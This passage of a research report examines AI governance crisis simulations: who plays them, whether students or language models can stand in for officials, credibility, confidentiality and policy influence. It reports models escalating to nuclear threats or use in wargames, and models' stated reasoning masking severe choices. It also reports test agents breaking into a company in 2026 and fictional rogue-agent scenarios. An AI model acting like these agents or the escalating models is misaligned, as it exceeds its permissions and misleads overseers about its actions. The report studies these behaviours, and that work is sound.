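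The record of participation is better for company staff. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia sent specialists to CISA's first exercise, and Intelligence Rising held four sessions for AI companies. Such staff can explain how a company detects an attack or tests a model. They usually cannot promise that the company will delay a product, and they may not know what the chief executive has told the board.

The cybersecurity executives at the US Army's exercise were advising a customer, but a lab leader in a governance simulation would face a harder question, such as whether to withdraw her company's best model while a competitor kept selling its own.

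Some exercises with senior players probably remain private. In a discussion of *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter says they know of at least two efforts to run tabletop exercises on AI but does not identify them. The same discussion describes five exercises on American government whose 175 participants included former governors, former cabinet members and top business executives, so busy and prominent people will evidently play when the subject matters enough to them.

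An AI company might have good reasons not to publicise its leader's part in a game. If she agreed to a shutdown during play, customers and investors could take it as company policy. Organisers could protect her by publishing only how many serving AI company executives took part and whether they played their own roles. Readers could then at least tell a lab's likely response from an analyst's guess about it.

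## Can students or AI models stand in for senior decision-makers?

Ministers and company executives are hard to recruit, so researchers often study students or members of the public instead, and some now use AI models. How much researchers can learn this way depends on what they want to know about ministers and executives.

### Choices and responses

Suppose researchers use the scenario about FlowGPT, the state-backed AI model, to find out whether an independent report on the danger would make officials more willing to shut it down. They recruit students as well as officials, and in each group they give the report to half the players, chosen at random. These results are invented:

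| Share who would shut the model down | Without the report | With the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Officials | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

Students are a poor guide here to what officials would choose. Without the report, only 30% of students would shut the model down, compared with 60% of officials. But the report's treatment effect, meaning the change it causes, is 20 percentage points in both groups. The difference between the two effects is (80 − 60) − (50 − 30) = 0, so researchers who had recruited only students would still have correctly estimated the effect on officials.

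Groups can also start out alike but respond differently to the same information. If half of the students and half of the officials favoured a shutdown without the report, students would look like good substitutes, even if the report persuaded only the officials.

Whether students and officials count as responding the same way also depends on the measure. The report raises support for a shutdown by 20 percentage points in both groups, but this is a two-thirds increase among students (from 30% to 50%) and a one-third increase among officials (from 60% to 80%). If 95% of officials had favoured a shutdown from the start, their support could have risen by at most 5 points.

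### Kertzer's comparison of elites and the public

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on members of the public or other easily recruited people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer compared how the two groups responded to 162 treatments (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022, *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*).

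The effects differed significantly between elites and the public for 39 of the 162 treatments (24%). Some of these differences were probably flukes, because at the usual 5% threshold about eight of 162 tests would look significant even if the two groups always responded identically. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 differences (11.7%) remained.

Kertzer also compared American foreign policy elites' views on foreign policy with the public's, using surveys from between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect the kinds of people who become elites rather than what they learn in office.

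A high correlation means that policies popular with one group tend to be popular with the other, but the groups' levels of support can still differ. If support for every policy were 20 points higher among officials than among the public, the correlation would still be perfect.

### A missing difference does not prove equality

Guntermann and Lenz read the original studies and removed 23 treatments that did not belong in the comparison, such as placebos and outcomes unrelated to politics. This left the share of significant differences at 12%. They then averaged similar treatments within the same study, because many of the elite samples were small and combining results makes real differences easier to detect. Of the 90 remaining effects, 21 (23.3%) differed significantly.

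Their more serious concern is that most treatments hardly affected anyone. Only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public, and 30 on elites. If neither students nor officials read the report on FlowGPT, the two groups will respond identically, but researchers will not learn how they would react to its contents. Treatment effects differed between elites and the public in 7% of cases where neither group responded significantly, and in 63% of cases where both did.

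The 63% is probably not the true rate either. It comes from a small number of treatments, and selecting those with significant effects tends to select overestimates, which can exaggerate the gap between groups. The evidence is consistent with elites and the public responding alike to most treatments, but also with the two groups differing quite often when a treatment has an effect.

Small samples make it particularly easy to miss a difference. Suppose that the report on FlowGPT really moves students from 30% to 50% but leaves officials at 60%, and that researchers recruit 400 students and 50 officials. Their estimate of the difference between the two effects will have a margin of error of about 29 points either way. They will detect the real 20-point difference only about 28% of the time. Otherwise, they will find "no significant difference" between the groups, even though the report persuaded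 only the students. Many real studies are even less likely to detect an effect. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

To show that two groups respond alike, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as 10 points. They then need enough players to rule out anything larger.

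### Studies that found differences

The best-known warning against using students comes from Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*. They gave students at an American public university and military officers the same counterterrorism problem. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The officers were also more inclined to accept a good enough option, while the students searched harder for the best one.

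If this difference in choices carried over to AI crises, a cabinet of students would wait too often and deliberate too long. But counterterrorism is close to officers' daily work, and they might be less decisive about a rogue AI model, for which they have no drill. We also can't infer much from officers about finance ministers, who may have their own reasons to wait.

Peez's *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues* examined both choices and responses during a real crisis. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 253 US executive staffers and 1,004 members of the public answered a question on whether to increase sanctions against Russia. Some, chosen at random, first learned that 80% of the public supported an increase.

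| Support for more sanctions | Without the poll | Effect of the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Executive staffers | 68.0% | +8.3 points |
| Public | 54.8% | +15.6 points |

Peez concludes that the public was far more responsive to the poll. The gap in baseline support is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap in responses is less certain. If Peez split each group evenly, I calculate roughly from these percentages that the gap in responses was 7.3 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the staffers may have responded just as much as the public, or hardly at all. The gaps also shrank when Peez matched the staffers with citizens of similar backgrounds, which fits Kertzer's findings.

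Experience does not always improve performance. In one study from Kertzer's collection, Helland, Monkerud and Løyning found that seasoned parliamentarians did worse than students in a lobbying experiment. In another, Rosenzweig found that ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, whereas politicians thought such support might help. This suggests that researchers should not rely on politicians to predict how voters will react.

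### The case for recruiting elites

Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) argue in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* that experiments on elites are well worth the effort. Officials have made similar decisions before and seem less afraid of losses than other people. They also have to satisfy voters, governments or donors who can end their careers.

Dietrich and colleagues are especially critical of experiments that ask ordinary people to act as if they were leaders. They cite a study by Renshon and Kertzer in which people who already favoured using force became more hawkish, and doves more dovish, when they took on a leader's role. AI governance simulations ask for the same kind of role-play, so a student who plays the president may express a more extreme version of their own views.

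Part of the argument for using elites also counts against using officials in games, since a serving minister brings her knowledge and habits with her but doesn't face most of the pressure of a real decision.

There is also a respectable case for using students. *In Defense of Studying College Students* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, presents research concluding that student participants are not an inherent problem, and that critics should perhaps have to show why they would be one. The blogger suspects that experiments suffer more from failing to resemble real life. The challenge to critics is fair, because a substitute gives a misleading treatment effect only if the effect depends on something the substitute lacks, and critics should be able to say what that is.

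In AI governance simulations, critics can often give a reason why senior officials would respond differently from students. For example, an inject might have the government's lawyers warn that shutting down FlowGPT would breach a contract. An official who has seen a court overturn her department's decision may take the warning seriously, while a student may ignore it. An inject about a failing power grid would probably alarm both of them.

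None of these experiments tested AI policy, and they generally recorded individual decisions rather than those of a team in a crisis. Discussion could make students better substitutes if one well-informed player corrects the others' mistakes, or worse ones if nobody knows enough to object. As Tecott points out, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues expect games with elite players and real interaction to resemble actual decision-making more closely than surveys do, but researchers still need to test whether the resemblance is close enough.

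Some games do combine teams with questions about AI. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations in 2023 as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's military use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. Running the same trial with students would show whether they respond to that information in the same way, the comparison AI governance most lacks.

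### Language models against experts in 2024

Language models can play at any hour and as often as a researcher likes. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, who played in 48 teams. The game appears to be the one that Schneider, a co-author, runs at Hoover about an AI-enabled weapon.

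Each team advised the American president during a stand-off between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, players decided how the navy could use the new weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move, players learned that the weapon had malfunctioned and caused Chinese casualties. China then tried either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

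Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, received the same briefings. In each game, one model wrote a conversation among six imaginary players and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly in frequency from the human teams' on 16 of the 21 possible actions over the two moves, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was the worst match for how the teams responded to changes in the scenario. The human teams responded to China's behaviour but showed no significant response to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, whereas GPT-3.5 also responded to the training. The agreement about accuracy and training is weak evidence that the models respond as people do, because a study with 48 human teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

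All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding an escalating crisis.

Human teams were also less likely to turn aggressive after choosing de-escalatory actions in the first move. The estimated probability that they would act aggressively in the second move was 65%, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models.

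The biggest obstacle to using these models as substitutes was that their decisions did not reflect who was supposed to be playing. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to the teams' decisions. Such models therefore cannot show how a minister's decisions would differ from a student's.

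The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss their decision. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Models that agree so readily would probably not have argued, as the FlowGPT officials did, about whether they were in a crisis at all.

Another experiment from 2024 attracted attention because the models escalated readily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Rivera and colleagues had each of five models control eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, with 27 actions to choose from. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated during a simulation. According to a policy brief by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. Because the experiment included only one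 such model, this is weak evidence that the training made the difference.

### Newer models against students

The models in those experiments are now obsolete, so the results cannot establish how current ones would behave. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models in four simulations that American universities had run with MBA students. Three were about geopolitical tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group of students chose one economic, one security and one political action for the country or organisation it represented. The models received the same reading and options.

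| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Same choice as the students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each decision had between three and six options, so random guessing would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The better models did well against that baseline in round 1, but none clearly beat it in round 2. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, which may explain some of the decline. The rest of the decline is a serious problem for AI governance simulations, because they are mostly about how players react as a crisis develops.

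However, low agreement may not be entirely due to the models. Another group of students might also have chosen differently from the first, and researchers would need to measure this before attributing the disagreement to the models. Solopova and colleagues at one point call the human choices expert judgement, but the players were students. A model that matched the students' choices perfectly would still need to be compared with officials.

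The students and the models both tended to choose more severe actions in round 2. Yet the models usually justified their choices by citing cooperation, stability and reducing risk, and seldom reasoned about how to defeat an opponent. Someone who read only the explanations could easily underestimate how severe an action a model would choose.

### Do the models escalate, or do the games make them?

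The models played much more ruthlessly in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to give way or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

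How the models played depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 but lost all three games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 often seemed passive in open-ended games, but it was prepared to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. A researcher who had tested only one kind of game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

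Accounts of Payne's results differ on what the models did in 95% of the simulations. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that they threatened nuclear strikes. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reports that they used tactical nuclear weapons. Threatening a strike is very different from carrying one out, so anyone who quotes the figure should first check which it describes.

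No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether human leaders would have behaved differently. Payne thinks simulations with AI models can be a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which contains a lot about coercion and nuclear strategy and relatively little about calming a crisis. Schneider suspects something similar. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that the AI "is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general famous for his aggressive views, but added that her team did not really know why.

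A War on the Rocks article replying to Panda and Reddie suggests that the game's objectives are to blame. In its simulations, AI models played two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, and also after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

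The result is useful, but the authors ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game had different objectives from Payne's, but it also let players describe any action instead of choosing from a menu. A menu that lists many kinds of attack may itself encourage players to attack.

The two explanations can both be true. A model may have learned in training that nuclear threats are a normal way to win, but act on this only when told to win. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could run the same crisis with and without an explicit objective, and with and without a menu, and test both models and human teams in every version. If people who had to win escalated as much as the models, the objective would be the more likely cause. If they kept looking for a compromise, there would be more reason to think the cause lies in the models. The same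 question applies to human players in Intelligence Rising, because the game has victory rules.

Running one model thousands of times would not show whether it can stand in for senior decision-makers. According to the reply, every run shares the model's biases, so repetition measures that model more precisely without bringing the results closer to human behaviour. Using several models from different companies helps, but Solopova and colleagues found that four of their six models tended to make similar choices, so even a majority of models could make the same mistake.

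### Which research can use substitutes

Students and models are both suitable for testing a game before other people play it, because testing doesn't require them to behave like ministers. Models can try a rule hundreds of times and may reveal that one side can win in the first round. Students are more likely to show that an instruction is confusing or that a turn is too short.

Students can also take part in experiments on how a change affects people in general, such as whether a visible countdown makes teams share less information with their allies. There is no obvious reason to think ministers would respond in the opposite direction, so students are a reasonable place to start. If the result will inform policy, the researchers should repeat the experiment with people closer to power and report how large a difference they can rule out. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that advisers, diplomats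 and senior military officers can often serve as proxies for presidents and prime ministers.

Officials are the weaker choice for studying how the public would react to an AI crisis. Mintz and colleagues suggest that students could represent the public in experiments, though a broader sample of citizens would be better.

Language models cannot yet replace people in research on how people decide, but they are useful for generating possibilities that a human team can then examine. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, takes roughly this approach. It gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and insights from human exercises to explore scenarios rather than predict them. Models also belong in a game when the research is about the models themselves. If a government expects to consult a model in a crisis, an organiser could let one advise the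 officials playing the game and see whether they follow its advice.

Researchers need real senior decision-makers to find out how often such people would make a particular choice, such as shutting down a national AI champion or attacking a rival's AI system. They also need them to find out what an institution knows and can do. If a student or an AI model plays the energy minister and is asked how long the power grid could run without its AI system, the player can make up a plausible answer, and the rest of the game will go ahead as if it were true.

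## What makes players find a simulation credible and speak freely?

Even a real energy minister may make up an answer when someone in a simulation asks her how long the power grid could run without its AI system. The briefing may have left out facts her officials would have given her, or it may be a question they would settle without her. She may also know the answer but not want to give it in front of a journalist.

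A poor briefing reduces fidelity, which is how closely a simulation reproduces the features of the real situation that matter to its purpose. Asking players to decide something that is someone else's job reduces relevance, which is how closely the decisions match those players face in their own posts. The journalist undermines trust. Players need to believe that the organisers are running the exercise fairly and will not pass on what they say to people who could use it against them.

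A simulation can meet one of these conditions and fail another. An AI company could have its security team hunt for a rogue agent in a perfect copy of the company's network, but if a vice president is watching, an engineer may not admit that she has never tested the backups. The CSIS game for members of Congress had the opposite problem. The reporters had left, but the lawmakers were making decisions outside their jobs.

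### Technical detail, authority and pressure

Incident responders need accurate technical detail, such as what an AI agent can do and what traces it leaves, because their decisions depend on it. They also notice mistakes quickly. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) includes an essay by Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College about a large game for students at several war colleges. A computer simulation helped decide the results of air attacks, and the players commanding the aircraft kept complaining about those results. The staff eventually found that the program gave the aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a rule written before pilots had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. Players who knew less about aircraft might have concluded that night attacks fail.

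A minister needs less technical detail, since she would also rely on a short expert briefing in a real crisis. It matters more that the right people are in the room and that she has the powers she would really have. Weuve and colleagues warn that overly specific information can steer players towards particular actions. For example, if a briefing gives the address of the data centre that runs a dangerous model, players may spend the session discussing how to cut off its electricity.

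Students can manage with simplified technology, but the organisers have to describe each institution's powers correctly because most students could not spot a mistake. Students also need enough time to think about why a decision is hard, whereas responders should sometimes have to act in real time.

Simulations can put players under pressure more easily than one might expect. In the survey of MIT's players, 50 of 77 described their involvement as extreme or intense. Barringer and Whaley report that very few thought the lack of consequences for their jobs spoiled the atmosphere of crisis, partly because they wanted to perform well in front of their peers. But players may take more risks without real penalties, so tension is weak evidence that they are deciding as they would at work.

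One player at MIT pointed out that in real life people can rarely concentrate on a single problem. A minister in an AI crisis might also have a budget vote that evening and a rail strike the next day. Organisers could interrupt the player in that role with such business, although most try to prevent distractions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for instance, say that one advantage of in-person games is that players spend less time on email.

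### Why players stop believing

Players may lose confidence in a simulation after it starts, even if the organisers spent weeks on the opening scenario. At MIT, 74 players named the main things that made their games unrealistic. Of these, 38 blamed the control team, which guided events and decided how quickly time passed, and only 15 mentioned the scenario's assumptions or projections.

Players are more likely to accept a surprising result if they know the odds beforehand. Weuve and colleagues explain that players who understand the range of possible outcomes will attribute an unlikely one to luck instead of suspecting a plot by the control team. For example, a facilitator can announce that a cyberattack has a one-in-five chance of succeeding before rolling the dice.

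Players also need to know why an action failed. According to Rubel, umpires often lack the time to explain this, so players have to guess before making their next decision. This lack of information is unrealistic, because a real minister could phone someone and ask.

### Scenarios set years ahead, and scenarios that come true

The further ahead a scenario is set, the more players have to imagine. Barringer and Whaley argue that no scenario can spell out everything that would be different, so players fill the gaps with what they know about the present. In a game set in 2035, when AI systems do most of the work of government, a player acting as a minister may still ask her staff for an options paper by Friday. The game would then show how today's government might cope with the AI of 2035.

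Barringer and Whaley also mention the opposite approach of making the scenario as different from the present as possible, so that experts have to give up their usual assumptions. They preferred to keep the world familiar and change only the problem under study. RAND's "Day After" exercises, set only 12 to 18 months ahead, take a similar approach.

Scenarios set so close to the present go out of date quickly. In spring 2025, RAND began running Robot Insurgency, in which players argued about who was behind a cyberattack that rogue AI agents had carried out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was far smaller than the attack in the scenario, but its source was also unclear at first. Hugging Face disclosed the breach several days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

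With a precedent like this, organisers no longer have to persuade a sceptical official that AI agents could attack a company without anyone ordering it, and they can copy details from the real case. However, players may now guess the twist in the second turn, and they may assume that the next incident will also begin with a company's test going wrong. Staff from OpenAI or Hugging Face would find it hard to play freely in a scenario that resembled their employer's conduct.

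The precedent also makes groups harder to compare. A group that played Robot Insurgency today would know about the Hugging Face breach, even if RAND had not changed the script. If this group suspected AI agents sooner than earlier groups did, that might just be because they knew about the breach. Organisers can partly allow for this by asking players at the start which real incidents they have in mind.

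The rules of long-running games go out of date too. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising in 2019, they saw top researchers gathering at DeepMind and made talent the main source of a company's advantage. They have since seen computing power become a dominant factor. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" to reflect newer research on governing advanced AI, but excluded the games that used it from their study. Designers often have to choose between keeping the rules up to date and keeping the games comparable.

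A scenario can still be useful if it gets a date or a technology wrong, because Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. A scenario needs replacing when players would no longer face its central decision, for instance because a new law has settled who may shut down a dangerous model.

### Fitting a scenario to a country and its laws

RAND has written separate scenarios about energy in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. Adapting a scenario to another country involves more than changing the place names, because different people may have the power to act. RAND Europe ran its FlowGPT scenario in three countries. A Dutch prime minister cannot simply give orders to other ministers, and in Germany the states run most of the police. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so part of the decision might be the Commission's to make.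 If an organiser wrongly told a minister that she could ban the model by midnight, she might stop taking the rest of the exercise seriously.

To avoid this, organisers can list the main decisions in the scenario, along with who may legally take each one and whose agreement they need. A lawyer from the player's own department could check the list in an hour or two. If nobody has the power to order a shutdown, the organisers should leave that gap in the scenario, because players will learn more by discovering it than by using an invented power.

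Players who act above their real rank need extra help. Weuve and colleagues think that a former ambassador could reasonably play the American president in a large political game, but that a junior naval lieutenant would be a bad choice. People in unfamiliar roles tend to go back to making the kinds of decisions they know, so an AI engineer playing the president might start trying to debug the model. Organisers can reduce this by supplying the information and options that a president's staff would prepare, as RAND does.

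Tailoring each session makes it more relevant but harder to compare with the others. If French players act against FlowGPT after 20 minutes and German players after an hour, the French may have been quicker because a president could settle the matter, or because their version of the scenario was more alarming. Organisers could be more confident that the institutions contributed to the difference if they gave every group the same incident, evidence and time, and varied only the offices and legal powers. With only one group per country, though, the difference could still come from the individual players.

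### Who pays, and what the organisers believe

RAND's AGI centre started its exercises on its own initiative and pays for them from operating income and gifts, which protects them from a client who wants a particular answer. It names its donors and says they have no influence over the findings. But the donors for Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI, and donors don't need to interfere if they fund people who already share their concerns.

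The designers of Intelligence Rising openly want to raise awareness of AI risks, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. Their concerns may be justified, and people who were not worried about AI would have had less reason to create the game. Still, an executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated may suspect that the game will go wrong whatever she does.

Weuve and colleagues list a preordained outcome among the ways games fail. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, insist that the players' own side must be able to lose. In a game about AI risk, it must be equally possible for things to go well. Organisers could write an alternative second turn in which the alarm turns out to be false, and draw lots to choose which version to play after players have committed to a response. If the alarm was false, players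 who had shut down half the country's data centres would have to justify that decision. Inviting someone who doubts the risks to help write the scenario would also make it more credible to other sceptics.

A government host can attract senior players, but a regulator may later investigate companies it invited, so company staff will probably speak more freely if a university or research institute runs the session.

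### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

Powerful people can also change a simulation while the organisers are running it. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) draws on his experience at the Naval War College to describe interference by the game director's superiors, senior players and the sponsor who asked for the game. He objects that these people are rarely experts in game design and have an interest in the result.

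Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while leading a team in it. The game director lacked the skill and courage to stop the changes, so the sponsor, a serving four-star officer, got much worse results. On another occasion, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin their boss's highest priority. He refused to continue until he had met the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them.

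He therefore recommends asking every sponsor four questions, in this order:

- What do you want?
- Why do you want it?
- Why don't you have it?
- When are you leaving your post?

The sponsor's leaving date matters because the results are of little use to someone who has already moved on. Asking why the sponsor does not already have what they want can reveal political obstacles and earlier failures. For instance, a ministry may have no plan for shutting down a dangerous AI model because two departments both claim the job. The exercise should then probably include both departments and make them settle the dispute.

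Downes-Martin advises directors to recruit senior players, not just invite them. The director meets each candidate early, explains the design, adopts any good suggestions and asks them to commit to playing the game as designed. If a senior player still tries to change it during play, the director should stop the game and bring in the sponsor. If the director's superiors order the change, the director has to make it but should record it and its likely effects in the report. Downes-Martin also wants the game's funding to come from outside the sponsor's control.

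This advice is sensible, though the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Downes-Martin cites a magazine article to support his claim that senior people are overconfident about their ability to control events. Senior players can also be right when they object to the design, especially in AI simulations, whose designers may know a lot about AI but have never attended a cabinet meeting. A minister who objects that nobody would bring her a particular decision may have found a real mistake. The facilitator can write down her objection, continue the game as planned and discuss the objection in the debrief.

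Rubel describes a subtler kind of interference, in which a sponsor who wants to control the output may have the planning done in advance, choose sympathetic participants and have them discuss the results. The report then says that "the game demonstrated" something, although no game took place. He doubts that anyone can fix this while large contracts and careers are at stake, and suggests a "wargaming inspector general" to observe major games and report on them.

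The main concern in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* is games that look valid but lead decision-makers into bad choices. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend putting sponsors on the opposing team and never letting them play their own side or adjudicate. An AI company that pays for a test of its security plan could therefore play the attacker. They also advise organisers to fit the game to the sponsor's existing beliefs as far as possible, without letting those beliefs determine the design or the findings. This is difficult, especially for an organiser who hopes for another contract.

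### Who is watching, and who will read the report

Players often behave differently when officials from their own organisation are watching, according to Weuve and colleagues. Knowing who will read the report can have the same effect, which is why most professional military games have a non-attribution policy. Under such a policy, organisers may report what someone said but not who said it.

This does not help an engineer whose boss is sitting beside her. Organisers could hold a separate session for junior staff and give their superiors only the combined results. If everyone has to play together, organisers could use an anonymous survey afterwards to ask players what they avoided saying because of who was there. The answers would at least show where the written record is incomplete. Weuve and colleagues suggest that organisers ask themselves a similar question about each game's wider audience.

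### Rival AI companies in one room

Non-attribution gives AI companies less protection because there are so few of them. If one player mentions that her company delayed a model after it attacked a test server, the others can probably guess which company she works for.

Companies also have reasons to keep their plans from one another. A release date or the size of a training run would help a competitor, and details of a security weakness would help an attacker. Someone who admits that a model may be unsafe could be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Under competition law, rivals who discuss delaying their products may seem to be agreeing not to compete. This is particularly awkward in AI governance, where a joint delay is one of the responses organisers may most want to explore.

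It would be safer for players to represent fictional companies with fictional models, and nobody should have to say whether a decision matches their employer's plans. Their employers' lawyers could agree beforehand on a list of forbidden subjects, such as prices, customers and real release dates. A competition lawyer could attend and stop any discussion of them.

Organisers can't use fictional companies to find out what the real ones can do. Suppose they want to know whether each company could shut down every copy of its most capable model within a day. Each company could answer privately, and the organisers could publish only whether all of them said yes. If the published answer were no, a company that had said yes would still learn that at least one rival could not do it, and the companies would have to decide whether they could accept that.

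The organisers could also run a separate session for each company, but they would miss how rivals react to one another. They could then hold a joint game between fictional companies, using the private answers to make it realistic. Any government officials who attend should state in writing how they may use what they hear. No organiser can promise that a court will never demand the notes, so note-takers would be wise to leave out company secrets that the exercise does not need.

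### When secrecy prevents checking

All these protections make it harder for outsiders to judge the results. If only the organisers know what the players said, nobody else can tell whether the report is accurate or whether the sponsor removed an embarrassing finding, so a deceptive organiser can also benefit from the secrecy.

Organisers can protect the speakers and still usually publish the script, the rules, the important rulings and the number of players of each type. Downes-Martin and colleagues also recommend that an independent board review a game, from its objectives to its analysis. Smith and colleagues' report on Robot Insurgency had two peer reviewers, but both were RAND colleagues. An outside reviewer could read the session notes under the same promise of confidentiality, then state publicly whether the report matched them. This would be better than having the reviewer sit in the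 room, which would give the players one more person to worry about.

This would not work for every group. If the players are three ministers or the heads of four AI companies, even a list of the roles might identify them, and they may refuse to let an outsider see the notes. The organisers could accept those terms and use the session only to advise the participants, but they should not then cite it in public as evidence of how leaders would behave in a crisis.

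## Do simulations change what governments and companies do?

A private session can change a minister's mind and, in turn, her department's plans, but a published report has no such effect if nobody with authority reads it. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) claims that wargames have a long history of influencing policy, but gives no examples. Examples do exist, though it is often hard to tell whether the game caused the change in policy.

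### From attendance to a decision

Simulations usually influence an organisation in four steps. People attend, they learn something, someone turns the lesson into a recommendation, and someone with authority makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. We count a plan, rule, budget or decision as uptake if we can trace it back to the simulation's results.

| Step | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
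|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A count of players by job and seniority | The total number of people "reached" |
| Learning | The same test before play, after play and months later, for players and for similar people who did not play | Players' opinion that they learned a lot |
| Recommendation | A dated document that names an action, the person who should take it and the event in play that prompted it | A general call to be better prepared |
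| Decision | A changed plan, rule or budget, with drafts or minutes that link the change to the simulation | A later policy on the same subject |

Attendance is the easiest step to document. The *2025 Impact Report* (2026) from Climate Interactive, a nonprofit that makes climate policy simulators, lists 379,844 people reached and 4,771 decision-makers engaged through workshops and simulations. The second figure includes decision-makers whether or not they listened during the workshop or changed a budget afterward.

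The steps don't always come in order. A player with enough authority can act the next morning without waiting for a written recommendation, and a ministry can adopt a recommendation after all the players have left.

In AI governance, RAND's reports contain recommendations, which is the third step. CISA's playbook is a published procedure, though it is unclear how much the players shaped it. The influence of a simulation would also be unclear if an AI law or company policy cited it, since officials may cite an exercise because it supports what they had already decided. Organisers can reduce this uncertainty by asking players, before play starts, to write down what their organisations already intend to do about the problem in the next six months.

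### What 949 leaders did after using En-ROADS

Climate policy has better evidence about senior participants than AI governance does. En-ROADS, a free online model developed by Climate Interactive and MIT's Sloan School of Management, lets users change policies, such as the price of carbon or support for electric transport, and calculates the effects on temperature, energy prices, air pollution and other outcomes. In a facilitated session, leaders suggest solutions and see how much difference each one makes.

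UMass Lowell (2026) describes a study of 949 decision-makers who took part in 37 of these sessions. The participants included state representatives, foreign service officers and executives from technology, energy and finance companies. The lead researcher, Juliette Rooney-Varga, works at the university.

Afterwards, participants better understood how large and urgent the problem is and were more motivated to act. They were also better at recognising which measures achieve a lot, such as carbon pricing and more efficient buildings, and which achieve little, including popular ones such as planting trees and funding research on nuclear fusion. Online sessions worked about as well as meetings in person. UMass Lowell does not give the size of any of these gains or mention a comparison group.

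*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* measured such gains in an earlier study of World Climate, a related role-play. About 800 to 860 people answered questions before and after playing. The share who understood how carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere rose from 33% to 50%, and the share who understood the human role in climate change rose from 74% to 85%. Intent to act rose by 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average player finished with a stronger intention to act than about 61% of players had at the start. That is a real but modest change, and some of it may come from players giving the answers they think the organisers want.

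Only about 300 of the 949 leaders in the En-ROADS study (32%) completed both surveys, and those who liked the session were probably more likely to fill in the second one. If, hypothetically, 60% of the 300 later took some action, the share among all 949 could be anywhere from 19% (if none of the other 650 acted) to 87% (if all of them did). Narrowing this range would require information about the people who didn't reply.

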